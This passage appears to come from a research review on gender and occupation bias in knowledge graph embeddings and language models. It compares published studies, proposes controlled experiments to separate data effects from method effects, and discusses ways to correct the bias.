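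Du and colleagues fixed the random seed and trained on a single thread to make the results repeatable. This makes it easier to attribute a change to the edited triples, but another seed might not give the same reductions. They also did not test whether the triples that influence TransE have the same effect on another method. Their Hessian formula applies only to TransE, but they could have trained DistMult on the edited graph without it.

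Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) ran such a test on word embeddings in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*. They used influence functions to find the New York Times articles that contributed most to the association of men with science and women with the arts in embeddings trained with GloVe. They then removed 10,000 of these articles, less than 1% of the collection, and trained five embeddings on the rest with a different method, word2vec. The average bias score in word2vec fell from 1.35 to 0.11, so the articles chosen for their effect on GloVe had also caused most of the measured bias in word2vec.

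The change was even larger in GloVe, so the method still mattered. The score also depends heavily on a few rare words, such as "hers" and terms from astronomy, so a small set of articles can change it more easily under both methods. Both methods also learn from which words appear near each other, so they may have more in common than TransE and DistMult do. We found no equivalent test for knowledge graph embeddings.

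## Do models that learn from text show the same bias?

Some newer link prediction methods combine a knowledge graph with a language model, which learns patterns from large amounts of text. Their designs differ from TransE and DistMult far more than those two differ from each other, so a shared bias would be more surprising. Experiments on text models have also separated the causes of bias better than most work on graphs has.

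### Three embeddings and a language model

In 2023, Schwertmann and colleagues compared TransE, DistMult and RotatE with SimKGC, which uses two copies of the pretrained language model BERT. One copy turns the head's description and the relation's name into a vector, and the other turns each candidate tail's description into a vector. Each description is the opening section of the entity's English Wikipedia article. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

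The dataset is a sample of Wikidata5m in which the head of every triple is a person. Wikidata5m has no gender relation, so Schwertmann and colleagues added gender facts from a January 2022 copy of Wikidata. The final sample has 3.1 million triples, 1.4 million entities and 225 relations, with 5% of the triples held back for testing. The figures below are based on each model's top answer and averaged over nine classes: eight common occupations and "OTHER". We calculated the last column, which shows the score from putting everyone in "OTHER".

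| | TransE | DistMult | RotatE | SimKGC, basic | SimKGC, extra negatives | Everyone in "OTHER" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right tail ranked first, all relations | 32.0% | 22.0% | 22.9% | 60.1% | 60.1% | – |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.54 | – |
| Precision, men / women | 0.043 / 0.042 | 0.043 / 0.047 | 0.041 / 0.044 | 0.49 / 0.45 | 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.043 / 0.047 |
| True positive rate, men / women | 0.09 / 0.05 | 0.109 / 0.108 | 0.08 / 0.05 | 0.32 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.43 | 0.111 / 0.111 |

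Schwertmann and colleagues conclude that SimKGC is more biased than the embeddings and suggest that the additional text is the reason. SimKGC's gap in precision is 0.02 or 0.04, depending on the version, compared with at most 0.004 for the embeddings. Its gap in true positive rate is 0.08 or 0.12, compared with at most 0.04.

The last column suggests a simpler explanation for the embeddings' small gaps, which is that they rarely identify the named occupations correctly. A model that almost never predicts "lawyer" can't treat male and female lawyers very differently. DistMult's scores are almost exactly those of a program that puts everyone in "OTHER", so it seems to have hardly ever predicted any of the eight named occupations. TransE and RotatE have an even lower average true positive rate than that program. Schwertmann and colleagues point out that the embeddings predict occupations poorly,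 but they still describe the results as fairly unbiased.

SimKGC's gap in true positive rate also favours women, which the size of the gap alone doesn't show. The gap may be unreliable, because the test set's only female footballer adds either 0 or 0.11 to the women's average.

The published demographic parity gap seems to compare the shares of men and women among the people predicted to have each occupation, since the two rates add up to 1 for every model. The printed formula instead compares how often men and women receive each prediction. In the test records, men hold 83% of the places in an average class, which by our calculation is a gap of 0.67. All five models have a smaller gap, so none of them increases the skew in the records on average. The two versions of SimKGC come closest to 0.67, so on this measure the text models reproduce the skew more closely than the embeddings do.

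### What the comparison leaves open

SimKGC differs from the embeddings in at least four ways: its score function, its training objective, BERT's pretraining text, and the descriptions. Any of these could change its bias. The descriptions are a particular problem because a Wikipedia article usually gives a person's occupation in its first sentence. SimKGC may often get the occupation from that sentence instead of inferring it from other facts, which would make it more accurate and also change its gaps.

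The two versions of SimKGC are equally accurate and differ only in which wrong answers they train against, but the gap in true positive rate was 0.08 for one and 0.12 for the other. This difference is as large as that between RotatE and the basic SimKGC. Schwertmann and colleagues report no repeat runs, so it may be due to chance rather than the change in training.

Two controls would help separate the causes. Training SimKGC from random weights instead of BERT's would remove what BERT had learned from other text. Giving SimKGC only entity names would remove the descriptions, although first names would still reveal most people's gender. The second control would need no new data because the dataset already includes a short name for every entity. The 2025 comparison by Das, Soni and colleagues added the graph methods CompGCN and GeKC but had no model that uses text.

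### Adding a graph to a language model

A cleaner comparison starts with one language model and adds a graph to it. Kraft and Soulier (2024), in *Knowledge-Enhanced Language Models Are Not Bias-Proof*, compared the language model RoBERTa with KEPLER and CoLAKE, two modified versions that also learned from Wikidata. They used several tests of bias:

| Test | RoBERTa | KEPLER | CoLAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
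| CrowS-Pairs: how often the model prefers the more stereotypical of two sentences (50% is ideal) | 58.65% | 58.17% | 58.50% |
| StereoSet: combines avoiding stereotypes with avoiding nonsense (100 is ideal) | 67.11 | 65.50 | 66.45 |
| SEAT, gender: a sentence version of the Word Embedding Association Test (0 is ideal) | 0.940 | 0.789 | 0.329 |
| SEAT, religion (0 is ideal) | 0.127 | 0.890 | 0.332 |
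| Wikidata facts completed correctly, men / women | 19.4% / 12.7% | 18.8% / 13.1% | 21.0% / 13.8% |

The averages on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet hardly changed, and all three models still completed more facts about men than about women. Kraft and Soulier conclude that adding a graph does not solve the problem of bias. But some individual scores changed a lot. KEPLER's score for religion on SEAT was seven times RoBERTa's, while CoLAKE's score for gender was about a third of RoBERTa's. Both models learned from Wikidata, so the way a model incorporates a graph may matter as much as the facts in the graph. Without repeat runs, or a version of RoBERTa with the same amount of extra training but no graph, we can't be sure of this.

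The stable averages also don't show that the bias comes from the original text. Wikidata has far more men than women, so the graph may have a skew similar to the text's. If so, combining them cannot show which one a model's bias comes from.

Ma, Zhao and Okumura (2024), in *Debiasing Large Language Models with Structured Knowledge*, propose using organised facts to reduce a language model's bias. This is compatible with Kraft and Soulier, since facts chosen for that purpose could have a different effect from all of Wikidata. Kraft's doctoral thesis, *On Knowledge in AI* (2025), which includes the RoBERTa study, repeats the conclusion that adding a graph does not free language models from bias.

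In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) tested retrieval-augmented generation with document collections skewed in opposite directions. In this method, a program looks up documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. One collection contained only stereotypes, such as "women don't know how to drive", and another contained the same kind of sentences with the groups reversed. They gave both to 16 language models and asked questions that lacked the information needed for an answer, so the right response was "unknown". The bias score is the percentage of stereotypical answers minus the percentage of answers that reverse the stereotype.

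On the gender questions, all 16 models scored higher with the stereotypical documents than with the reversed ones. By our calculation, the average score was 15.6 with the stereotypical documents, 2.0 with the reversed ones and 7.3 with no documents. Zhang and colleagues write that the reversed documents reduced every model's bias, but their table shows small increases for three models on these questions.

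The models still differed widely when given the same documents. With the stereotypical collection, scores ranged from 2.3 to 39.8, a spread nearly three times the average effect of switching collections. So the data can push every model in the same direction while the amount of bias depends heavily on the model. The exact proportions mean little, because Zhang and colleagues chose collections that were as one-sided as possible. These models received the documents when answering, whereas a graph embedding learns from its triples during training. The effect on embeddings could therefore be larger or smaller.

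### Tracing a bias to documents

Brunet and colleagues used influence functions to find and remove the newspaper articles that contributed most to a gender bias in word embeddings. The study included several controls that most graph studies lack.

Their bias score is the Word Embedding Association Test, applied to words about science and the arts. For each word c, they calculate

g(c) = average cosine between c and the male words − average cosine between c and the female words.

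The score is then

B = (average g of the science words − average g of the arts words) ÷ standard deviation of g over both sets.

With eight words in each set, as here, B cannot exceed about 1.94.

They first trained ten GloVe embeddings on 1.4 million New York Times articles with different seeds. The average score was 1.14, with a standard deviation of 0.12, which showed how large a change had to be to distinguish it from the variation between seeds. They then estimated the effect of removing each article, removed the most influential ones in sets of 100 to 10,000, and trained five new embeddings for each set. For comparison, they removed random sets of articles. They repeated this with a small version of Wikipedia and with a second bias, the association of musical instruments with pleasant words and weapons with unpleasant ones.

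The estimates predicted the actual changes well, with an r² (the squared correlation) of at least 0.985 in all four combinations. Of the 40 sets of influential documents, 38 changed the bias significantly when removed. Only two of the 36 random sets did, about as many as we would expect by chance, which shows that losing some text is not enough to change the bias.

Simple counts were much worse than influence functions at finding the documents that contributed most to the bias. In the Wikipedia experiment, Brunet and colleagues picked documents by their effect on a table of how often words occur together. Removing the top ten by this method reduced the bias by 4%, compared with 40% for the top ten chosen using influence functions. Some of the most influential newspaper articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only related ones. Counts of occupation triples could likewise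 miss biases that come from other facts in a graph.

Removing 1,000 articles, or 0.07% of the collection, reversed the direction of the bias. An article's effect depends on what else is in the collection and on how the score works, so this result doesn't mean that these articles held all the bias and the rest were neutral. If every article contributed a fixed share of the bias, these would account for more than 100% of it. The experiment shows which changes to the data would change the bias, but not how much of the bias comes from the data and how much from the method.

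Brunet and colleagues also measured how well the methods agree by calculating bias scores for 2,000 random sets of words under each method. Agreement was high, with an r² of 0.80 between GloVe and word2vec and 0.73 between GloVe and the table of word counts. *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) found some consistency between embeddings too, reporting that the bias in word vectors covering two languages can roughly be predicted from the vectors for each language alone.

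Knowledge graphs may well show less agreement than text. A common word such as "science" appears in thousands of articles, so different samples of text will give it similar vectors. A person in a graph may have only three or four triples, and removing one can cut the person's only link to an occupation.

### Swapping training data between language models

Swapping finetuning datasets between language models can test whether a bias comes from pretraining on a large collection of text or from finetuning, a shorter round of training on instructions and answers. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and finetuned some copies of each on Tulu-2 and others on Flan, the two models' instruction datasets. They used three seeds for each of the four combinations.

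They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect, in which a choice depends on how a question is worded. Scores run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. The table shows the scores for four of the biases, averaged over three seeds. Belief bias here means judging a valid argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
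| Belief bias | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| In-group bias | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Stereotyping | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.06 |

Belief bias and the framing effect clearly depend on the pretrained model, since changing the instruction data makes little difference. In-group bias, or favouring one's own group, doesn't consistently depend on either. Stereotyping is the most similar of the 32 biases to those in this report, but it is near zero in every combination of pretrained model and instruction data, so the experiment doesn't show where it comes from.

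To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues grouped the models first by pretrained model and then by instruction data. They used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when models are closer to their own group than to the other. The score was 0.104 when they grouped models by pretrained model, 0.028 by instruction data and 0.014 at random. They conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining, and they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had finetuned.

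The ranking of the two causes is convincing, but a silhouette score of 0.104 is low. By our calculation, models finetuned from different pretrained models were on average only about 12% further apart than models finetuned from the same one. Much of the remaining variation is probably noise. For OLMo finetuned on Tulu-2, the standard deviation between seeds averages 0.10 over the 32 biases, nearly as large as the average size of the scores, 0.11. Its bias towards the status quo was −0.53 and −0.44 with two seeds and 0.27 with the third, although its accuracy on a general knowledge test was 45% or 46% with all three. Méroué and colleagues similarly found that equally accurate link prediction runs often made different predictions.

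The experiment also can't show whether the pretraining data or the architecture is responsible. OLMo and T5 learned from different text, but they also differ in design and size, and "pretraining" covers all of these differences. Itzhak and colleagues write that pretraining one design on several collections of text would help separate their effects but would cost too much.

### Running these experiments on graphs

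Computing time is much less of an obstacle for graph embeddings. TransE and DistMult start from random vectors, so there is no earlier training stage to account for, and a researcher can change the method and the data independently. Radstok and colleagues did this with two methods and two versions of each graph, but they reported no repeat runs. Du and colleagues needed about 40 minutes to train TransE on a sample of Freebase. At that speed, training two methods on two versions of the data with five seeds each would take 20 runs, or about 13 hours. Training on another version of the graph, with randomly chosen people removed or added, like the random sets of Brunet and colleagues, would show whether a change in bias came from the gender balance or from editing the graph at all.

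The swap would suit SimKGC, which has two training stages. A researcher could take two pretrained language models, train each on an ordinary sample of Wikidata and on a gender-balanced one, and see whether the bias depended on the language model or the graph. One training run took Schwertmann and colleagues 45 minutes on four graphics processors, so 20 runs would take about 15 hours, not counting the tests. The researcher would have to keep the descriptions the same in both versions or leave them out, because they could carry the original skew into the balanced graph. The result might also differ from that of Itzhak and colleagues. Their finetuning taught models to follow instructions, while training on a graph teaches SimKGC facts about particular people, including their occupations, and could change its gender bias much more.

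## Does agreement between methods show that the data is the source?

The argument from agreement has five steps:

1. The embedding methods have different designs.
2. They learned from the same facts.
3. Their bias profiles agree.
4. If different methods give the same result, something they share probably causes it.
5. They share the data, so the data is the source of the bias.

Inferring from agreement that the data is the source is the weakest step in the argument, because the methods usually share other things too. Keidar and colleagues recognized this in 2021, naming the classifier as another possible source. The bias profiles also agree only partly. Methods have agreed on broad patterns but much less on individual occupations, where Das and colleagues found many overlaps close to chance.

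### How much agreement should count

Agreement between methods supports the data explanation only if agreement is more likely when the data is the source than when it isn't. Suppose that, before comparing methods, we think the bias profile is equally likely to come from the data or from something about the models. The table applies Bayes' rule to invented probabilities to show how likely the data explanation becomes once we know whether two methods agree.

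| Situation | Chance of agreement if the data is the source | Chance of agreement if it is not | Data explanation after agreement | Data explanation after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very different methods | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% | 20% |
| Closely related methods | 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% | 33% |
| Very different methods, noisy scores | 0.3 | 0.1 | 75% | 44% |
| The rival explanation is a shared training procedure or classifier | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% | 50% |

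Closely related methods such as DistMult and ComplEx would often agree even if their score functions caused the bias, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the data is the source. TransE and DistMult make a better test. If they agreed, the odds in favour of the data would be 4 to 1. Agreement from a third method unlike either of them would raise the odds to 16 to 1, but agreement from a close relative of DistMult would raise them only to about 5 to 1.

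With noisy scores, disagreement hardly counts against the data, while agreement is rarer but still informative.

In the last row, agreement between methods is not evidence for either explanation over the other. If a shared classifier could produce the same profile from any embedding, we would expect agreement under both explanations. Adding more methods would not help unless they used a different classifier.

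### What else the methods share

In the study by Keidar and colleagues, the four FB15k-237 embeddings came from one software pipeline, PyKEEN, which also determined their settings. The four Wikidata5m embeddings came from another, GraphVite. Within each dataset, the embeddings also shared a type of classifier and a rule for dropping rare attribute values.

Different methods can also be trained in the same way. Méroué and colleagues used the same loss function (cross-entropy), number of negatives (500), batch size and dropout rate for all their methods. This makes the score functions easier to compare, but it also means that every method could pick up the same skew from training. As the example of actors and umpires showed, the choice of negatives alone can change which occupation a model predicts.

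"The same data" can mean the full graph or a sample of it. Researchers usually train on a small sample, which may have skews of its own. Radstok and colleagues found that researcher was by far the most common occupation in a March 2021 copy of Wikidata, at 20%, while footballer was the most common in Wikidata12k, the sample they used for training. If every method linked footballers to men on this sample, the link might be real, but its influence on the embedding could depend on how researchers chose the sample.

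Radstok and colleagues suggest two reasons for skews in the full graph. Some facts are easy to import automatically, such as the names of people who write scientific papers, and editors add what interests them. So if we find that "the data" causes a bias, we still don't know whether the bias comes from society, the editors, the import programs or the sampling.

### What disagreement shows

Disagreement between methods does not rule out the data as the source either. In her 2021 thesis, Bourli compared TransE with TransH, a variant that projects entities onto a separate plane for each relation before applying the shift. For each method, she listed the five most biased occupations on each side of four comparisons. By our count, the two methods' lists share 20 of 30 occupations for religion, nationality and ethnicity in FB13, but none of the ten for gender in her Wikidata sample.

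The most male occupations in the Wikidata sample were:

- **Stored facts (θ):** footballer, politician, university teacher, baseball player, lawyer
- **TransH:** footballer, politician, American football player, military personnel, Australian rules football player
- **TransE:** bishop, antiquarian, archbishop, flying ace, colonial administrator

TransE's list hardly looks random, since nearly all bishops and flying aces have been men. Both methods seem to have learned real links between gender and occupation, but they rank different ones as the strongest. Part of the difference comes from popularity, because θ gives more weight to large occupations and TransH's scores follow it more closely. Bourli suggests that TransE performs poorly when an entity has several correct answers for one relation, and that this matters more in the Wikidata sample, which has 268 relations, while FB13 has 13.

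The same two methods can therefore agree well on one graph and not at all on another. Researchers who tested only FB13 might conclude that the bias comes entirely from the data, while researchers who tested only Wikidata might attribute it to the methods.

A faulty training run can also make methods disagree, as may have happened with the ComplEx embedding of Keidar and colleagues.

### Data and method can act together

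The question "data or model?" assumes that we can divide a bias between the two. Often we can't, because a method may amplify or weaken a skew that is already in the data. A simple formula for this is

predicted odds = (odds in the data)ᵇ,

where the odds are the number of men per woman in an occupation. If b is above 1, the method amplifies the skew, and if b is between 0 and 1, it weakens it. Suppose method A has b = 2 and method B has b = 0.5:

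| Men in the data | Predicted by method A | Predicted by method B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 94% | 67% |

Method A's prediction is 44 points above an even split. If we balance the data, the excess disappears, so the data seems responsible for 100% of it. If we keep the data and switch to method B, the excess falls to 17 points, so the method seems responsible for 62%. Both calculations are correct, and they add up to more than 100% because the excess needs both causes to reach its full size.

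Methods A and B both predict more men than women because the data has more men. Their agreement would be good evidence that the data determines the direction of the bias, if no procedure the methods share could have determined it. It would do little to explain why the predicted share of men is 94% under one method and 67% under the other.

This simple formula also keeps occupations in the same order, from most male to most female, under both methods. It can explain why methods differ in the amount of bias but not why their lists of the most biased occupations differ. For the lists to differ, the methods would have to treat some occupations differently from others, perhaps because those occupations are rare or their holders have other facts in common.

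Bourli tested amplification on artificial graphs whose bias she knew exactly. Each graph had 100,000 people and 200 occupations, and the only facts about people were their gender and occupation. She filled each "male" occupation with men 80% of the time and each "female" occupation with women 80% of the time. Then she trained TransE and TransH and compared the number of men and women in the top K predictions with the number expected from the data.

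In graphs with equal numbers of men and women, TransE mostly amplified the bias of the most biased occupations, while TransH did not. The two methods were equally accurate, ranking the right answer in the top ten for 96% to 97% of test queries. In a second set of graphs, where 70% of the people were men, TransE also predicted too many men for many female occupations. The planted bias was the same in both sets, so the overall ratio of men to women also affected the predictions.

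The ranking step alone could explain some of this amplification. When a person's occupation is hidden in these graphs, the only information left about them is their gender. For a male-dominated occupation, the best possible model would therefore rank all the men whose occupations are hidden above all the women. Its top ten would be all men, even though women hold 20% of the jobs. An embedding can therefore learn the right probabilities and still produce exaggerated lists. This doesn't explain why TransH behaved differently, but Bourli also trained it for fewer passes through the data (400 instead of 600), which could be a factor.

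*Mitigating Relational Bias on Knowledge Graphs* (Chuang, Lai and colleagues, 2022) provides a closer comparison of designs, with DistMult and RGCN trained on the same graphs. Its RGCN uses DistMult's score function but also draws on each entity's neighbours, and each extra layer reaches one link further. The table shows the gender gaps on FB15k-237, averaged over occupations. A larger number means more bias.

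| Gap between men and women | DistMult | RGCN, two layers | RGCN, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions linking occupations to gender | 0.028 | 0.074 | 0.027 |
| True positive rate for those predictions | 0.031 | 0.091 | 0.053 |
| Predictions of people's occupations | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.141 |
| True positive rate for those predictions | 0.196 | 0.291 | 0.249 |

Chuang and colleagues conclude that using information from further away in the graph amplifies the bias in the data. They report that a one-layer RGCN was much less biased than those with two or three layers. By our count, the three-layer version has a larger gap than DistMult in nine of 12 comparisons across three graphs. But adding the third layer reduces three of the four gaps in the table, so the bias does not always grow with distance.

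The models were also rather inaccurate. DistMult's MRR on FB15k-237 was 0.15, about half the 0.31 that Méroué and colleagues measured. Chuang and colleagues don't report the spread between runs, so some of the differences could be noise. Their results still make it hard to believe that the data alone determines the size of a bias. The results provide no evidence about its direction, because all four measures ignore which gender has the higher value.

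### An experiment that would separate the causes

Comparing methods on one unchanged graph cannot separate these explanations. A better experiment would train every method on several versions of each graph:

- **Original:** the graph as it is.
- **Shuffled:** the same graph, with the gender labels randomly redistributed among people. The numbers of men and women stay the same, but gender no longer has a link to occupation.
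- **Planted:** the same graph, with the labels redistributed to create a link of known size.

Each combination of method and version needs several seeds, as in the study by Méroué and colleagues.

Suppose we train TransE and DistMult with five seeds on each version and measure how much more often they predict "athlete" for men than for women. In the stored facts, the gap is 0 percentage points in the shuffled version, 10 in the original and 20 in the planted one. These are invented average results:

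| | Shuffled | Original | Planted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 2 | 16 | 30 | 16 |
| DistMult | 2 | 10 | 18 | 10 |
| Average | 2 | 13 | 24 | 13 |

Suppose also that runs with different seeds have a standard deviation of 4 points in every cell. Analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, divides the variation among the 30 runs into four parts:

1. **Data.** The averages for the three versions differ from the overall average of 13 by −11, 0 and 11. Each version has ten runs, so the sum of squares is 10 × (121 + 0 + 121) = 2,420.
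2. **Method.** The two methods' averages are 3 points above and below 13. With 30 runs, this comes to 30 × 9 = 270.
3. **Interaction.** If the effects of data and method simply added up, TransE would score 27 on the planted version, but it scores 30. Four of the six cells are off by 3 points in this way, which gives 20 × 9 = 180.
4. **Seeds.** Each cell contributes four times its variance of 16, which gives 6 × 4 × 16 = 384.

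The total is 3,254, so the data accounts for 74% of the variation, the method for 8%, the interaction for 6% and the seeds for 12%.

These percentages depend on which versions of the data the experiment includes. If we left out the planted version, the data's share would fall to 64% and the seeds' share would rise to 27%, although the methods would be the same. Comparing how strongly each method responds to the data is more useful. From the shuffled to the planted version, the gap in the facts rises by 20 points, while TransE's gap rises by 28 and DistMult's by 16. TransE therefore multiplies the skew by 1.4 and DistMult by 0.8. In this example, the data determines the direction of the bias and the method affects its size.

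The shuffled version tests for a shared cause other than the data. Both methods still have a gap of 2 points on it, but this could be chance, since the standard error with ten runs is about 1.3 points. If both had a gap of 10 points, their agreement could not come from a link between gender and occupation in the facts. We would then suspect the training procedure, the measure or the unequal numbers of men and women. Each seed should have its own shuffle, because a single shuffle might leave a link by accident.

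We could also train on shuffled labels but measure the bias using people's real gender. Any remaining gap would have to come from other facts, such as first names or the teams people played for. This is realistic, because Arduini, Noci and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Learning for Debiasing Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, removed the gender relation from the graph and found that embeddings still captured gender.

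The experiment should also vary the training procedure, for example by using two loss functions or two ways of drawing negatives. Otherwise, we could not tell how much of the bias depends on a procedure that all the methods share. Three graphs, three versions, four methods, two training procedures and five seeds would require 360 runs. If each run took 40 minutes, as in Du and colleagues' work, the experiment would take ten days on one graphics processor. This is feasible, but we found no study that has done it.

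### Where to correct a bias

Radstok and colleagues argue that the data causes the bias and that experts should therefore correct the data. This is clearly right for false facts. In July 2018, Google's and Apple's assistants reported that the comic book writer Stan Lee had died, probably because a Wikidata user's script had added the false claim. Correcting Wikidata fixes such an error for everyone who uses it, but changing one embedding method would not.

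Most gender bias in graphs does not come from false facts. Kraft and Usbeck point out that balancing the data cannot work when there is nobody to add, as with female US presidents in Wikidata. Adding invented ones would make the graph an unreliable record of history. In the earlier experiments, balancing had inconsistent results even where enough women were available.

Another approach leaves the facts alone and changes the training. In 2020, Fisher and the three colleagues who had developed the score-change measure with him proposed adding a penalty to the loss. As Kraft and Usbeck describe it, the model predicts a person's sensitive attribute, and the penalty grows as these predictions move away from a target chosen in advance. If the target is an equal probability for every religion, for example, training pushes the model towards treating every religion as equally likely for each person.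 In experiments by Fisher and his colleagues, the penalty reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, probably because related facts still carried some of the same information.

This approach is called adversarial because the training has two opposing goals, detecting the attribute and hiding it. Arduini and colleagues applied a different version to finished embeddings. A filter changes each person's vector, and a second network is trained to predict gender from the result. According to Kraft and Usbeck, a classifier could then predict gender barely better than chance, while predictions of occupation were as accurate as before.

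Radstok and colleagues object that such embeddings are neutral only with respect to the detector, and that a more powerful model might still find the attribute. For example, suppose equal numbers of people are at each of four points, with men at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and women at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Logistic regression, which adds up weighted coordinates, would give everyone a 50% chance of being male. A detector that multiplied the two coordinates would identify everyone correctly, because the product is 1 for men and −1 for women.

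Whether this matters depends on how people use the embedding. DistMult's scores are linear in the person's vector, so in this example men and women would have the same average score for every occupation. A neural network that used the same vectors to recommend candidates for a job could still treat the two groups differently.

A similar problem affects Bourli's method, which subtracts the gender direction from each occupation's vector. By our derivation, the full correction makes the score-change measure zero for every occupation under dot-product TransE. But people's vectors don't change, so teams, schools and other facts can still separate men from women. Kraft and Usbeck cite the same criticism of the word-embedding method on which Bourli based hers, that it reduces bias only by its own measure.

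Chuang and colleagues also changed the training but not the graph. They added a penalty for occupations that score differently with "male" and "female", and a second term that keeps the vectors for the two genders apart. On FB15k-237, this reduced the four gaps for three-layer RGCN by 30% to 93%, while its MRR stayed at about 0.17. The penalty targets something very close to what the measures capture, so we should expect some improvement. In their comparison, an existing adversarial method had larger gaps than ordinary TransE on three of the four measures, and a lower MRR.

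These results show that changing the model can reduce a bias even if it came from the data. Similarly, if a method amplifies every skew, a more balanced dataset will reduce its bias, even though the amplification comes from the method. Knowing the cause helps predict which corrections will work, but it doesn't show which is best.

That choice depends partly on who is making it. Wikidata's editors can add missing women and correct errors, which benefits everyone who uses the graph. A company that downloads a ready-made embedding may be able to change only the vectors or the program that uses them. The choice also depends on what the embedding is for. Keidar and colleagues note that gender can be useful for medical diagnosis, so removing it from every vector could make a medical system worse.
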